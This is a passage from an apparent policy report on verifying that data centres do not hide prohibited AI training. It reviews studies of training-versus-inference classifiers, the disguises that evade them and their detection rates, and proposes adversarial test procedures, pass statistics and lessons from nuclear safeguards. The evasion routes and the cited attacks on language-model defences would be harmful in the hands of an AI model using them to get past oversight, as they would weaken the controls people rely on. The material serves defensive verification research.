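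Gargiulo and Kulp also left out one disguise at a time. Their classifier still caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four disguises, but only 48–88% when a small add-on was trained among decoy inference. They then added a rule that checks for the brief power dip of an optimizer update, which raised detection of that disguise to 98–100%. Because they designed the rule for this disguise, the higher figure doesn't show how well the classifier would detect a new one.

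Kimpson and colleagues assumed an operator who knew the detector, its settings and its alarm threshold. They tried eight disguises at 46 settings, and the tracker detected at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of those settings. They generated their inference traces with their own model, which they had not checked against measurements, so a real site might look quite different.

The highest detection rates come from Kimpson, whose detector was trained only on declared work. It flagged at least 99.9% of windows in each of five groups of disguises, and 0.6% of windows of declared text generation. But all the AI work used one small model on one chip, and nobody had adapted the disguises to the detector. The detector also flagged training runs that discarded every update, so that the model learned nothing.

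### Trying the classifiers on new recordings

Kimpson also used his own recordings to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One had been trained only on ordinary workloads, and the other had also been trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises. The first detected none of the co-located training that most resembled inference. The second detected it but also flagged all declared prompt processing as training. A verifier using the second would have accused an honest operator whenever a customer sent a long prompt, and could not have predicted this from the earlier scores.

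The two studies used different sampling rates and filters, which may explain part of the failure. Kimpson therefore built a third classifier from new recordings that followed the published design, using the same chip and probe as his other tests. On its own recordings, it scored an average of 0.933 out of 1 across the types of work. On his other recordings, it detected 0.6% of the hardest co-located training and flagged all prompt processing. A difference in instruments can't explain that result, though the recordings differed in workloads and dates.

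The same work on the same chip can look different a few days later. In an exploratory check, Kimpson fitted a detector to about four minutes of text generation. It flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the text generation from other days. Fitting the detector to recordings from several days reduced this problem, but a real site would also change its models and software.

### Coverage by route

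The next table matches the four studies to the six routes through an inference site. The third column gives the lowest detection rate that any study reported for the final version of its main detector, in its standard configuration. The first row covers undisguised training, and the other rows cover disguises the detector was not fitted on. The third column excludes earlier versions and methods tried only for comparison, such as the published classifier that missed all of Kimpson's hardest co-located training. The last column shows whether anyone has reported a result for that route on a type of chip new to the classifier.

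| Route | What researchers tested | Lowest detection | What the evader knew | New chip type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole job mislabelled | Undisguised training, in all four studies | 96%, simulated (Kimpson and colleagues) | No attempt to hide | Yes |
| Mixed with real inference | Mixtures with test inference, but no customer traffic | 42.6% (Rahman and Tajdari) | Up to full access to an earlier classifier | No |
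| Split among machines or sites | Four disguises on up to eight chips in one server | 99.6% (Rahman and Tajdari) | How earlier classifiers had performed | No |
| Inference that supplies training | Nothing | – | – | – |
| Reshaped to resemble inference | Changes to timing, utilisation, memory use and work per step | 27% of five-minute windows, simulated (Kimpson and colleagues) | The detector, its settings and its threshold | No |
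| Interference with sensors or records | Training added to the reference recordings | 0% (Kimpson) | No adaptive attacker | No |

None of the four studies included reinforcement learning, so the largest gap in the testing is inference that supplies training. This gap will probably matter more over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge, which would make today's detection rates too optimistic.

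The result for split work looks strong, but the test covered little of the route. Rahman and Tajdari designed those four disguises in the round before they gave the evader access to a classifier. They also kept all the chips in one server, so they did not test slow exchanges between distant groups of chips.

None of the four studies directly measured the traffic between chips, one of the most promising signals. Rahman and Tajdari say that their classifier learned to recognise the exchanges typical of large-scale training. But their counters did not include NVLink, the direct connection that carries these exchanges, so the classifier can only have detected their side effects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that this traffic will be hard to fake if the verifier limits bandwidth well, but says that advances in distributed training may defeat the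 approach. It rates the sudden jump in power when thousands of chips start training together as a less promising signal, since an operator could avoid the jump cheaply by adding servers gradually.

Related research could help with the last route, where the verifier can't trust the chip's own readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending puzzles to a GPU and timing the answers. Late answers from a supposedly idle chip may mean that something else is using it. This method measures how busy the chip is but can't separate training from inference, so it is more useful for the compute balance than for the classifier. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* uses power readings to limit how much hidden computation is possible, whatever its type.

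### Why accuracy on honest jobs is not a detection probability

Suppose that a tenth of the windows at the example data centre contain training. A classifier that labels every window "inference" is 90% accurate and detects nothing. Testers can avoid this trap by reporting detection and false alarms separately, but a detection rate still depends on which training jobs they included. If jobs of type *j* make up a share *w<sub>j</sub>* of the test and the classifier detects a fraction *d<sub>j</sub>* of them, the tester reports

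Σ *w<sub>j</sub>* *d<sub>j</sub>*.

The tester chooses the shares *w<sub>j</sub>*, but a cheater who knows the classifier's weaknesses can pick the type of job with the lowest *d<sub>j</sub>*. For the 20 families that Rahman and Tajdari tested, this lowers detection from the average of 92.2% to 42.6%. Adding a thousand undisguised training jobs to the test would raise the average but would not make this cheater easier to detect. The 42.6% is an average over three versions of one disguise, so one of them may hide training even better.

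The lowest figure, 42.6%, is probably too pessimistic for pretraining, because an operator can't pretrain a new model with a small add-on. The next lowest is 59.1%, for training at low utilisation, and that disguise may be too slow for an operator in a hurry. However, the operator might find a disguise outside the 20 families that works better than any of them.

Something similar happened with proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme meant to let a developer prove it had trained a model. The developer saves snapshots of the weights during training, and a verifier repeats some of the steps between them. The designers argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as honest training. Other researchers later found ways to produce records that passed the checks with less computation, so the original tests had measured security only against the forgeries the designers had considered.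 Researchers have had far less time to attack workload classifiers. Gargiulo and Kulp published theirs in September 2026, and by November Kimpson had found training that one version missed completely.

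## Running the tests and deciding whether a classifier passes

A verifier can rely on a detection probability only if it comes from tests in which the attackers can respond to the classifier. The procedure proposed below does not come from a published scheme. It combines the safeguards targets from earlier sections with lessons from research on attacking AI systems and from aerospace, where inspectors may have to show that they can find a crack of a given size.

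1. Set the goal quantity, the deadline for an alarm and the false-alarm limit.
2. Freeze the classifier.
3. State what the attackers know and what they may spend.
4. Give each route to a test team.
5. Let the team adapt its disguises to the classifier.
6. Run fresh trials and measure how much prohibited training the team completes before an alarm.
7. After any repair, retest with cases the developer has not seen.

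A dispute over radiation monitors shows what can happen when a tester skips some of these steps. In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security was deciding whether to spend up to $1.2 billion on new port monitors that were supposed to distinguish nuclear material from harmless radioactive cargo such as ceramic tile. It tested three manufacturers' monitors in Nevada. In *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, Aloise and Rhodes (2007) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, told legislators that the tests were biased. Before the formal tests, the department had run almost all of the same materials past the monitors and let the manufacturers adjust their software to recognise them.

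The department had also hidden the nuclear material among cargo too weakly radioactive to mask it well. Government scientists had pointed this out months earlier, but the department said it could not get stronger materials before its deadline for certifying the monitors. It later described another set of tests as blind, although some of the nuclear materials were the ones staff used to calibrate the monitors every day.

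### Fixing the target and the classifier

The tester needs a definition of success before the first trial. In the earlier notation, with *r* as the response time in days and *p* as the fraction of throughput lost to the disguise, an alarm is useful only if the operator has so far completed no more than

*G* − *rsC*(1 − *p*).

For a goal of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and a 14-day response at the example site, this limit is about 52% of the goal quantity at full use and 95% at a 10% share. A tester who chose the deadline after seeing the results could set it just after the classifier's slowest alarm, so that every trial counted as a success.

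The tester needs a record of how much training took place in each trial that does not rely on the test team's own account. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for collecting raw evidence of what a cluster computed, without determining whether the work was permitted. Such a record could settle disputes about how far a run had progressed.

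The pass rule has to include the false-alarm limit, because a classifier that raised an alarm every day would detect every violation. Heida, in *Reliability of Nondestructive Inspection*, doubted that a single number could describe an inspection's reliability, and recommended minimum values both for finding flawed parts and for recognising sound ones. The tester should therefore mix honest trials at random with trials that contain violations, and not tell the people running the classifier which are which. If 59 month-long honest trials produce no alarm, the tester can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% a month. Showing that it is at most 1% takes 299 such trials.

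Freezing the classifier means fixing the model, its threshold, and the rule that turns flagged windows into an alarm. If the classifier recalibrates every month, the developer also has to fix the recalibration method in advance. Otherwise a developer could pass by using a low threshold for the hardest route and a high one for the honest trials, even though no single threshold would pass both. The first sign of this might be many false alarms after deployment.

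In *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation*, Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022) recommend a consistent threshold for the same kind of study in aerospace. They also advise storing each signal in its rawest form so that others can reanalyse it with a different threshold.

### What the attackers know and may spend

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines a threat model as a set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without one, a claim that a system is secure is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. In a classifier test, the attacker's goal is to reach the goal quantity before the verifier can stop the run. The test-case grid limits the attacker's capabilities by setting how much of the site the attacker uses and how much throughput the disguise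 may waste.

Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a designer should assume the attacker knows how the system works. The designer may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. The verifier's random choice of which windows to check meets both conditions, because the verifier can make a new choice every day. The classifier itself is a poor secret because a stolen copy would remain useful to an attacker until the verifier built a substantially different one, which could take months.

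The test team should get a complete copy of the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends giving attackers at least knowledge of a model's architecture and training algorithm and the ability to query it. A second team could work without the copy and learn only whether each run set off an alarm. If the classifier detects far more of the second team's runs than the first's, its performance depends on secrecy, which the verifier should not expect to last.

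The attackers have one budget for running the disguise, which the grid already limits, and another for finding it. The search budget should be large, because a state needs to find a disguise only once and can then use it on every run. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues against artificially limiting an attacker's computing power, since a system is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

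The tester can check whether a test stopped too early by plotting the classifier's detection rate against the time the team has spent trying to evade it. If the rate is still falling when the money runs out, a team with twice the budget would probably have evaded detection more often.

### Letting the test team adapt

Researchers who attack AI systems have repeatedly found that defences which did well in their designers' tests fail once attackers study them. Much of this evidence concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, altered to make a classifier get them wrong. In 2017 hardly any defences against them had faced adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence, but by 2020 nearly all had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, although the designers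 of almost all of them had run adaptive tests. The designers had often reused attacks that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting them to the new one.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found much the same in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. They bypassed twelve defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts. For most of the twelve, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

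These results can't be used to predict how often workload classifiers will fail. Someone attacking a language model can try thousands of variations with little effort, whereas someone disguising AI training still has to train a model at a tolerable speed, and the classifier gets many chances to detect it. The results are more useful as evidence about test methods, since the designers in both studies had run tests and drawn the wrong conclusion. Kimpson's experience with the classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published suggests that this field has the same problem.

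A test team should include engineers who have run large training jobs, with automated search to help them. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with people in a competition of more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded every time. The team also needs people who understand each route, since someone good at reshaping power use may know little about tampering with sensors.

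The teams should also try different kinds of disguise. Carlini and colleagues warn that many nearly identical attacks add little, so fifty settings of one method should not count as fifty disguises. They also suggest trying a new attack on a deliberately broken system. If a team can't beat a classifier with a known fault, such as the Kimpson classifier that missed all 188 hidden episodes, its failure to beat the real classifier is little evidence that the real one is robust.

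### How many trials a classifier has to pass

At the end of the search, each team names its best disguise for each case in the grid, and the tester runs that disguise repeatedly in new trials. Aerospace has a standard calculation for the number of trials. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* explains it for inspectors who must show, with 95% confidence, that they find at least 90% of cracks of a given size.

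Suppose a classifier's true detection rate is 90%. Its chance of detecting *n* independent runs in a row is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 29. A classifier with a lower detection rate has an even smaller chance. If a classifier detects all 29 runs, the tester can therefore claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

If the rule allows one miss, the tester has to add the chance of exactly one miss:

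0.9<sup>*n*</sup> + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

This probability falls below 5% at *n* = 46. For a 50% goal, five trials without a miss are enough, because 0.5<sup>5</sup> is about 3%. The last two columns of the table show how often a classifier that detects 99% of runs on every route would pass the test for the 90% goal.

| Misses allowed | Trials for a 90% goal | Trials for a 50% goal | 99% classifier passes one route | 99% classifier passes all six routes |
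|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 5 | 75% | 17% |
| 1 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 62% |
| 2 | 61 | 11 | 98% | 87% |
| 3 | 76 | 13 | 99% | 96% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. ASTM describes a common practice in which an inspector who misses one of 29 cracks gets 17 more, and passes by finding them all. This gives the inspector two chances to pass, which makes it easier than a fixed test that requires finding at least 45 of 46. An inspector with a 90% chance of finding each crack has a 4.7% chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.5% chance of passing at the second, or 7.2% in all, so the confidence is about 93%, not 95%. A tester who wants to allow for one miss should run all 46 trials whatever happens in the first 29.

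The tester can test each route at the 5% level, however many routes there are, because the classifier must pass every one. If at least one route is below 90%, that route has at most a 5% chance of passing its test, so the chance of passing all six is also at most 5%. The tester would need to correct for multiple tests if passing any one route were enough, because six tests offer more opportunities to pass by luck than one.

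Requiring a pass on every route makes the test harder for good classifiers. With no misses allowed, the 99% classifier in the table would fail on at least one route 83% of the time. If good classifiers fail, the verifier should run more trials instead of lowering the goal.

### When the cheater can repeat a miss

These figures assume that misses happen by chance. Suppose the tester tries 46 different disguises once each and the classifier detects 45. It passes by the rule above, with an average detection rate of 98%. But if the remaining disguise works every time, the classifier will never catch a state that finds and uses it.

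ASTM's conditions rule out this use of the formula because every trial must have the same chance of success. The 29 cracks therefore have to be of the same type and size, which for a classifier means 29 runs with the same disguise. Trials with 46 different disguises measure only how often the classifier detects the sort of disguise this team happened to produce.

The tester should therefore rerun any disguise that escapes detection, with different chips, dates and customer traffic. If the classifier normally detects that disguise 90% of the time, the chance of three more misses in a row is one in a thousand, so three misses are good evidence of a real weakness. The tester then treats the disguise as a separate case with its own series of trials. The classifier passes on a route only if it meets the goal against every disguise that the team can repeat, and the tester should report the lowest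 detection rate among those disguises.

That lowest rate has to come from fresh trials. Suppose the classifier detects each of 46 disguises 90% of the time, and the tester runs each disguise five times. The classifier has about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one disguise three or more times. Reporting the worst of the original results would make the classifier look much weaker than it is.

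A repeatable weakness can also go unnoticed if it affects only some versions of a disguise. In simulations, one run in eight had a training rhythm that let it escape Kimpson and colleagues' detector indefinitely. If the rhythm varied at random between trials and the detector eventually caught all the other runs, it would have a 2% chance of passing 29 trials but a 51% chance of passing the five trials for a 50% goal. An operator with a copy of the detector could keep choosing rhythms that escaped it. When a trial fails, the tester should find out what was different about it and check whether an operator could control that difference.

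Random testing is a poor way to find such weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker searching for it may find it.

If the worst result decides, a single strange disguise could disqualify a useful classifier. The grid limits this problem because a disguise counts only if the operator could finish the run within the time given for its case, which excludes, for example, a disguise that stretches the run to ten years.

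### What counts as one trial

A trial is a whole run, from the start of the prohibited training to an alarm or the last useful day. A tester who cuts one run into 29 windows has one trial. If *m* results have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they carry about as much information as

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent results. For 29 windows with a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

Recordings can share a source in less obvious ways. If the tester inserts the same recording of training into 29 different days of customer traffic, the trials show whether traffic affects detection, but the training is identical each time. The disguise should stay the same between trials, but ideally everything that would vary by chance in a real violation should vary, including the chips, the sensors, the software versions and the model in training.

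Parker and colleagues would have at least ten inspectors take part in a study, because people differ in skill. Copies of a classifier are identical, but the sites where they are used vary. If all 29 trials take place at one data centre, the result applies only there, so a verifier who wants to use the classifier elsewhere needs trials at several sites.

### From small tests to large runs

A full-size trial, which runs the example site at full use until day 15, the last useful day for an alarm, costs about $7.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Twenty-nine such trials would cost $209 million and occupy the site for 435 days, and the grid has 18 cases. Testers will have to do most of the testing with smaller runs, simulations and edited recordings.

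Small tests could underestimate or overestimate how well a classifier detects large runs. Thousands of chips working in step produce a stronger rhythm in a building's power use than eight chips do, which makes large runs easier to detect. But a large site has more customers, whose traffic may hide the rhythm.

Aerospace engineers measure how detection depends on crack size by testing cracks that range from ones inspectors almost never find to ones they nearly always find, then fitting a curve to the results. For a classifier, the tester could vary the share of capacity that goes to training from a fraction of a percent to 50%, and find the share at which detection reaches 90%. If the classifier detects everything in the test, the tester learns that it passed but not by how much.

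Parker and colleagues also warn against letting two properties vary together. If the deeper cracks in a study are also the longer ones, nobody can tell which property makes them easier to find. A tester who runs small models on eight chips and large models on 512 has the same problem. The tester should also run small models on 512 chips and, where they fit, large models on eight.

Results just above and below the target size also matter. The US government later retested the port monitors more rigorously, which GAO said in 2009 had made the results more credible. The new monitors did better than the old ones when light shielding around the nuclear material was close to the level in the department's guidance, but GAO noted that their advantage was smaller when the shielding was slightly lighter or heavier. A classifier that detects a 10% share well should therefore also be tested on shares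 of 7% and 15%, in case its developer has tuned it to the published case.

Simulation also has limits. After the Nevada tests, the department planned to make up for the missing cases with computer simulations that inserted nuclear signals into other data. Aloise and Rhodes replied that simulations were not as good as tests with real materials, citing a laboratory report that found them useful for comparing algorithms but not for measuring how vulnerable a system is. The edited year-long recordings described earlier are very similar to these simulations, so they can help a tester choose between two classifiers, but a pass should also depend on some real runs.

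One compromise is to establish 90% detection in small trials and then run five at full size. The five full-size trials would cost about $36 million. On their own, they would support only a 50% detection rate even if the classifier missed nothing, but they could reveal a serious failure that appears only at scale.

### Repairs and retests

When a developer repairs a classifier that failed, the retest needs new disguises because the developer has seen the old ones. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a system only on the attacks used in its training is likely to overestimate its robustness. Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule for detecting optimizer updates, for example, still needs to be tested against new disguises. The retest should cover every route, since a change that improves the classifier on one route can make it worse on another.

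Retesting also makes it more likely that a classifier will pass by luck. If a classifier detects exactly 90% of runs on its weakest route, it has a 4.7% chance of passing 29 trials without a miss. If the developer's changes between tests don't improve detection, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 38%. Unlike the six routes, repeated attempts need a correction, because the classifier only has to pass once.

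The tester can split the 5% across attempts, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. With no misses allowed, the first attempt takes 36 trials, the second 42 and the third 49. The first attempt also needs 72 months of honest trials instead of 59. A verifier should be suspicious if a developer passes on the seventh attempt under a rule that required 29 trials each time.

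A pass should also expire. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that classifying workloads from high-level chip information depends heavily on the current approach to building AI, which uses large language models and pretraining. The verifier should repeat the tests when training methods change noticeably and whenever the developer updates the classifier.

### How much to publish

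Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to release their code and trained models so that others can look for mistakes. This is good advice for research on workload classifiers, and it is how Kimpson found faults in Gargiulo and Kulp's work. A treaty verifier has more reason for caution, because anyone planning to cheat would also read what it published.

The procedure, the targets, the threat model and the pass rule can be public. Knowing them doesn't help an operator much, and the states under inspection will want to see them before they accept the results. The test cases should stay secret until the test is over, since a developer who knows them can tune the classifier to them, as the monitor manufacturers did. Before the test, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the case, for each test case. When the tester later reveals the cases,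 the parties can use the hashes to check that nobody swapped a hard case for an easy one.

Even a list of passes and failures reveals something about the cases, so the tester should retire each case after a few uses. The tester can publish most retired cases in full to help researchers, but a full description of a disguise that still works would give readers instructions for evading the treaty. For cases like this, the public report could give the route, the detection rate and the amount of training completed, and leave out the method.

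Aloise and Rhodes wanted a group with no part in buying the equipment to run any further monitor tests. In a treaty between rivals, experts from the state that fears the other will cheat have the strongest motive to find a weakness in the classifier. A joint team would use that motive, but both states would then learn which disguises work. The verifier would have to fix those weaknesses quickly or cover the routes by other means.

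### A sample result sheet

Readers of a test report also need to know its limits. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2008) found that a later report on the port monitors did not fully disclose the limitations of its results. The invented sheet below lists the conditions first.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site and goal quantity | 10,000 chips; 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP; 14-day response |
| Detection goal | At least 90% on every route |
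| Attempt | First, at the 2.5% level: 36 trials with no misses or 54 with one |
| Attackers' knowledge | Full copy of the classifier, but not which windows the verifier will check |
| Attackers' search budget | Eight people and 512 chips for three months per route |
| Honest trials | 72 site-months, no false alarms |
| Largest real run | 512 chips; results for larger runs depend on simulation |
| Expiry | 12 months, or earlier if the classifier or common training methods change |

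The results give the hardest case on each route. "Training completed" is the percentage of the goal quantity reached by the time of the slowest alarm that still came in time. The limit for a useful alarm is in brackets.

| Route | Case | Detected in time | Training completed (limit) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole job mislabelled | Full use | 36 of 36 | 3% (52%) | Pass |
| Mixed with real inference | 10% share | 53 of 54 | 61% (95%) | Pass; the miss did not recur in three reruns |
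| Split among machines or sites | Full use | 36 of 36 | 18% (52%) | Pass; no real run had more than 512 chips |
| Inference that supplies training | Full use | 5 of 36 | 50% (52%) | Fail, even with network taps and receipts |
| Reshaped to resemble inference | Full use, half of throughput lost | 7 of 36 | 70% (76%) | Fail; the team can repeat the disguise |
| Interference with sensors or records | Full use | 36 of 36 | 9% (52%) | Pass |

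The classifier detected 74% of all these runs in time, but an operator who knew the results would choose the route that uses inference to supply training, where it detected 14% of runs. It therefore fails as a check on the whole site. The verifier could still install it for the four routes it passed if other measures cover the remaining two. For example, a strict limit on how often new weights may enter the data centre would slow reinforcement learning whether or not the classifier detected it.

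## Routes missing from the list

The result sheet has one row for each of the six routes in the catalogue. A classifier could pass on all six and still miss a seventh that isn't in the catalogue. Something similar happened in Iraq, where nuclear inspectors accounted for the material on their list while the state spent a decade on a secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting.

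### Iraq before 1991

According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, the IAEA announced on 27 November 1990, less than two months before the Gulf War began, that its inspectors could account for all the safeguarded material in Iraq. The announcement seems to have been true, since a later IAEA report found that Iraq had diverted no safeguarded fuel. But in November 1991, a British minister told Parliament that Iraq had circumvented the safeguards (Hansard, 1991).

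Much of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre south of Baghdad that inspectors visited regularly. Demetrius Perricos, who led inspections in Iraq after the war, recalled in an interview for PNNL that inspectors had visited only two or three facilities there, under heavy escort. In April 1991 Iraq listed 23 buildings at the site, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

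*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning et al., 2010) attributes the failure mainly to the safeguards agreement, which in effect limited inspectors to certain points in declared facilities and gave the IAEA little information about the rest of the country. The agency could ask for a special inspection, but it had never used that power to look for undeclared material. It needed a reason to ask, and inspectors were unlikely to find one when they couldn't enter even neighboring buildings.

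Baute (2004), who headed the agency's Iraq office when he wrote *Timeline Iraq*, points to some evidence that was available elsewhere, in numerous open sources in the late 1980s and in information held by other governments. He blames the whole international community for assuming that states would keep their promises and that the agency therefore only had to check what they declared.

Inspections after the war found several enrichment programmes, and Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes the electromagnetic isotope separation programme as the biggest shock. This process sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than that of uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The radius of the path is proportional to the square root of the atom's mass, so the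 two radii differ by only about 0.6%. The United States had used the method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as too costly, and specialists widely regarded it as obsolete.

Cost did not rule out electromagnetic uranium enrichment for Iraq, which needed only enough uranium for a few weapons and could start from a basic design that had been public for decades. When inspectors tracked the enrichment equipment to a military camp in 1991, Iraqi guards kept them at the front gate while a convoy tried to leave by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and the Iraqis fired warning shots.

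Iraq also had a plan that the safeguards did cover, a late "crash programme" to recover highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel. The IAEA called this a "blatant and readily detectable violation", but Iraq never committed it because the war damaged its installations.

By 1991, experts already knew that electromagnetic separation worked, but they had dismissed it because other methods were better. The grid of test cases leaves out the 1,157-day runs for much the same reason.

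### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's own declaration gave inspectors something to question. In its initial report of 4 May 1992, North Korea listed a nearly completed reprocessing plant and stated that the plant had separated a small quantity of plutonium in 1990, as the IAEA later told the UN Security Council. Inspectors could then sample both the plutonium and the waste.

Reprocessing always leaves a little plutonium in the liquid waste. If both came from the same batch of fuel, the plutonium in the waste should have the same mix of isotopes as the product. Chemists can also estimate when the separation took place. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years, and reprocessing removes the americium that has built up. If *R* is the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 in the purified plutonium, the time since separation is about

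*t* = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + *R*) years.

One americium atom for every twenty of plutonium-241 means that about a year has passed.

The plutonium North Korea declared did not match the waste. According to the IAEA, the analysis suggested that the country had undeclared plutonium. The analysis could not show how much, because the waste has the same isotopic mix whether the separation produced grams or kilograms of plutonium.

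Measuring the rest of the waste might have answered that question. According to a United Nations account, satellite images supplied by the United States showed two undeclared structures of a type that usually holds nuclear waste. North Korea had planted trees to disguise them. It refused a visit, saying the buildings were military, and then refused a special inspection, which the agency's Board endorsed in February 1993.

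In a document for a conference of the United Nations (1995), North Korea blamed an error in the IAEA's calculations and said its scientists had poured solution from a plutonium experiment into the waste tank in 1975. Old waste could have changed the mixture, but giving the agency access to the two structures would have been a good way to support that claim. A decade after the declaration, the IAEA still could not verify that the declaration was correct and complete.

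### What the IAEA changed

At the end of 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a plan to strengthen safeguards in about two years. The plan had two parts. The first needed no new legal authority and included getting design information earlier and using satellite imagery and environmental sampling. The second needed the consent of states and led to the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997.

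IAEA's *Strengthening measures* lists what a state accepts under the Protocol. Among other things, the state must report on nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and on its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. It must also give inspectors short-notice access to every building on a site. Baute thinks that inspectors with that access would have prevented most of the hidden work at Tuwaitha.

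In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. A particle of highly enriched uranium indicates enrichment regardless of which machine produced it, so the method can reveal a process that nobody has listed. Sampling does not show how much material the state has.

In the late 1990s, the agency also drafted the Physical Model, a catalogue of the known technical processes for turning raw uranium into weapon-usable material, including electromagnetic separation. For each process it lists indicators, such as specialised equipment, unusual purchases or characteristic waste. An analyst who knows that a state has bought large magnets and built a heavy power supply can look up what the combination might mean. Acquisition path analysis draws on this catalogue.

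| Gap | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Unvisited buildings on an inspected site | Short-notice access under the Protocol | States that have not accepted the Protocol |
| Plants under construction | Design information as soon as the state decides to build | States that conceal the decision |
| Secret processing of nuclear material | Environmental sampling | The need to sample in the right place |
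| Equipment and research without nuclear material | Wider declarations under the Protocol | Dual-use items, which also have ordinary uses |
| Signs that an analyst might not recognise | The Physical Model | Processes that nobody has described |

States left some of these gaps on purpose. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that states could agree on the Protocol only after negotiators reduced its cost and its effect on industry. Its equipment lists leave out dual-use items, and states must report exports but not imports, with no systematic verification.

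### A reactor at Dair Alzour

Syria later showed that a good list of routes is little help if nobody looks in the right place. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) dates the start of construction at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, to 2001. The building was allegedly a gas-cooled graphite reactor, a well-known source of plutonium. Israel bombed it in September 2007, but nobody told the agency about the alleged reactor until April 2008, after Syria had levelled the site. Commercial satellites had photographed the building throughout its construction.

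The agency then had to work out what had been there. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) describes processed uranium particles, a layout comparable to that of a North Korean reactor, and river pumps that could cool 25 megawatts. Syria said the pumps supplied a water treatment plant, but it connected them to that plant only after the bombing. The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It could not assess three other sites because Syria would not let inspectors in.

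Events have supported that conclusion. In July 2026 the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's told the agency about a hidden store of natural uranium metal. Inspectors had to tear down walls to reach it, and it held about 73 tonnes, more than seven significant quantities, according to Liechtenstein (2026) in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* reports that the agency found Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself. In *Syria*, a British statement to the Board, Farrey (2026) still only hoped that Syria would adopt an Additional Protocol, 29 years after the Board approved the model text.

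### An answer for unfamiliar activity

The AI measures proposed below adapt these lessons and do not come from a published scheme. The simplest is to allow the classifier to output "unrecognised".

Many classifiers have no label for workloads that fit none of their classes. *Minos* (2026), for example, sorts GPU workloads into a finite number of classes by their power use and performance. This works well for predicting power demand, with an average error of 4% across 18 workloads. But if a verifier's classifier has only the labels "training" and "inference", it will give one of them to a workload unlike either. It may do so with high confidence, because its confidence score only compares the two.

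*Accurate Open-set Recognition for Memory Workload* (2022) defines a different task, in which a classifier assigns a stretch of computer activity to a known class or labels it unknown. The test includes workloads that the developers kept out of the training data. For AI verification, the classifier could label a window "unrecognised" if it is more than a set distance from the nearest known class. Kimpson's detector already treats everything unlike declared work as suspicious. If the classifier kept "training" as a separate label, the verifier could raise an alarm for known kinds of training and ask the operator about unrecognised windows.

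Those questions take time to answer. If 1% of 10,000 honest windows are unrecognised, inspectors must resolve 100 cases, which would take 50 hours at an assumed half-hour each. A verifier that sampled 10,000 windows a day from one site would need about seven full-time inspectors there. Checking every window is infeasible, because the 10,000-chip example site produces 10,000 windows every five seconds.

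Inspectors can detect some training from the number of unrecognised windows alone. Suppose the operator trains in 10% of the sampled windows and the classifier labels a fifth of those windows as unrecognised. The daily total of unrecognised windows rises from 100 to 290, which inspectors would notice. If the operator trains in only 0.1% of windows, the total rises by about two, well within normal variation.

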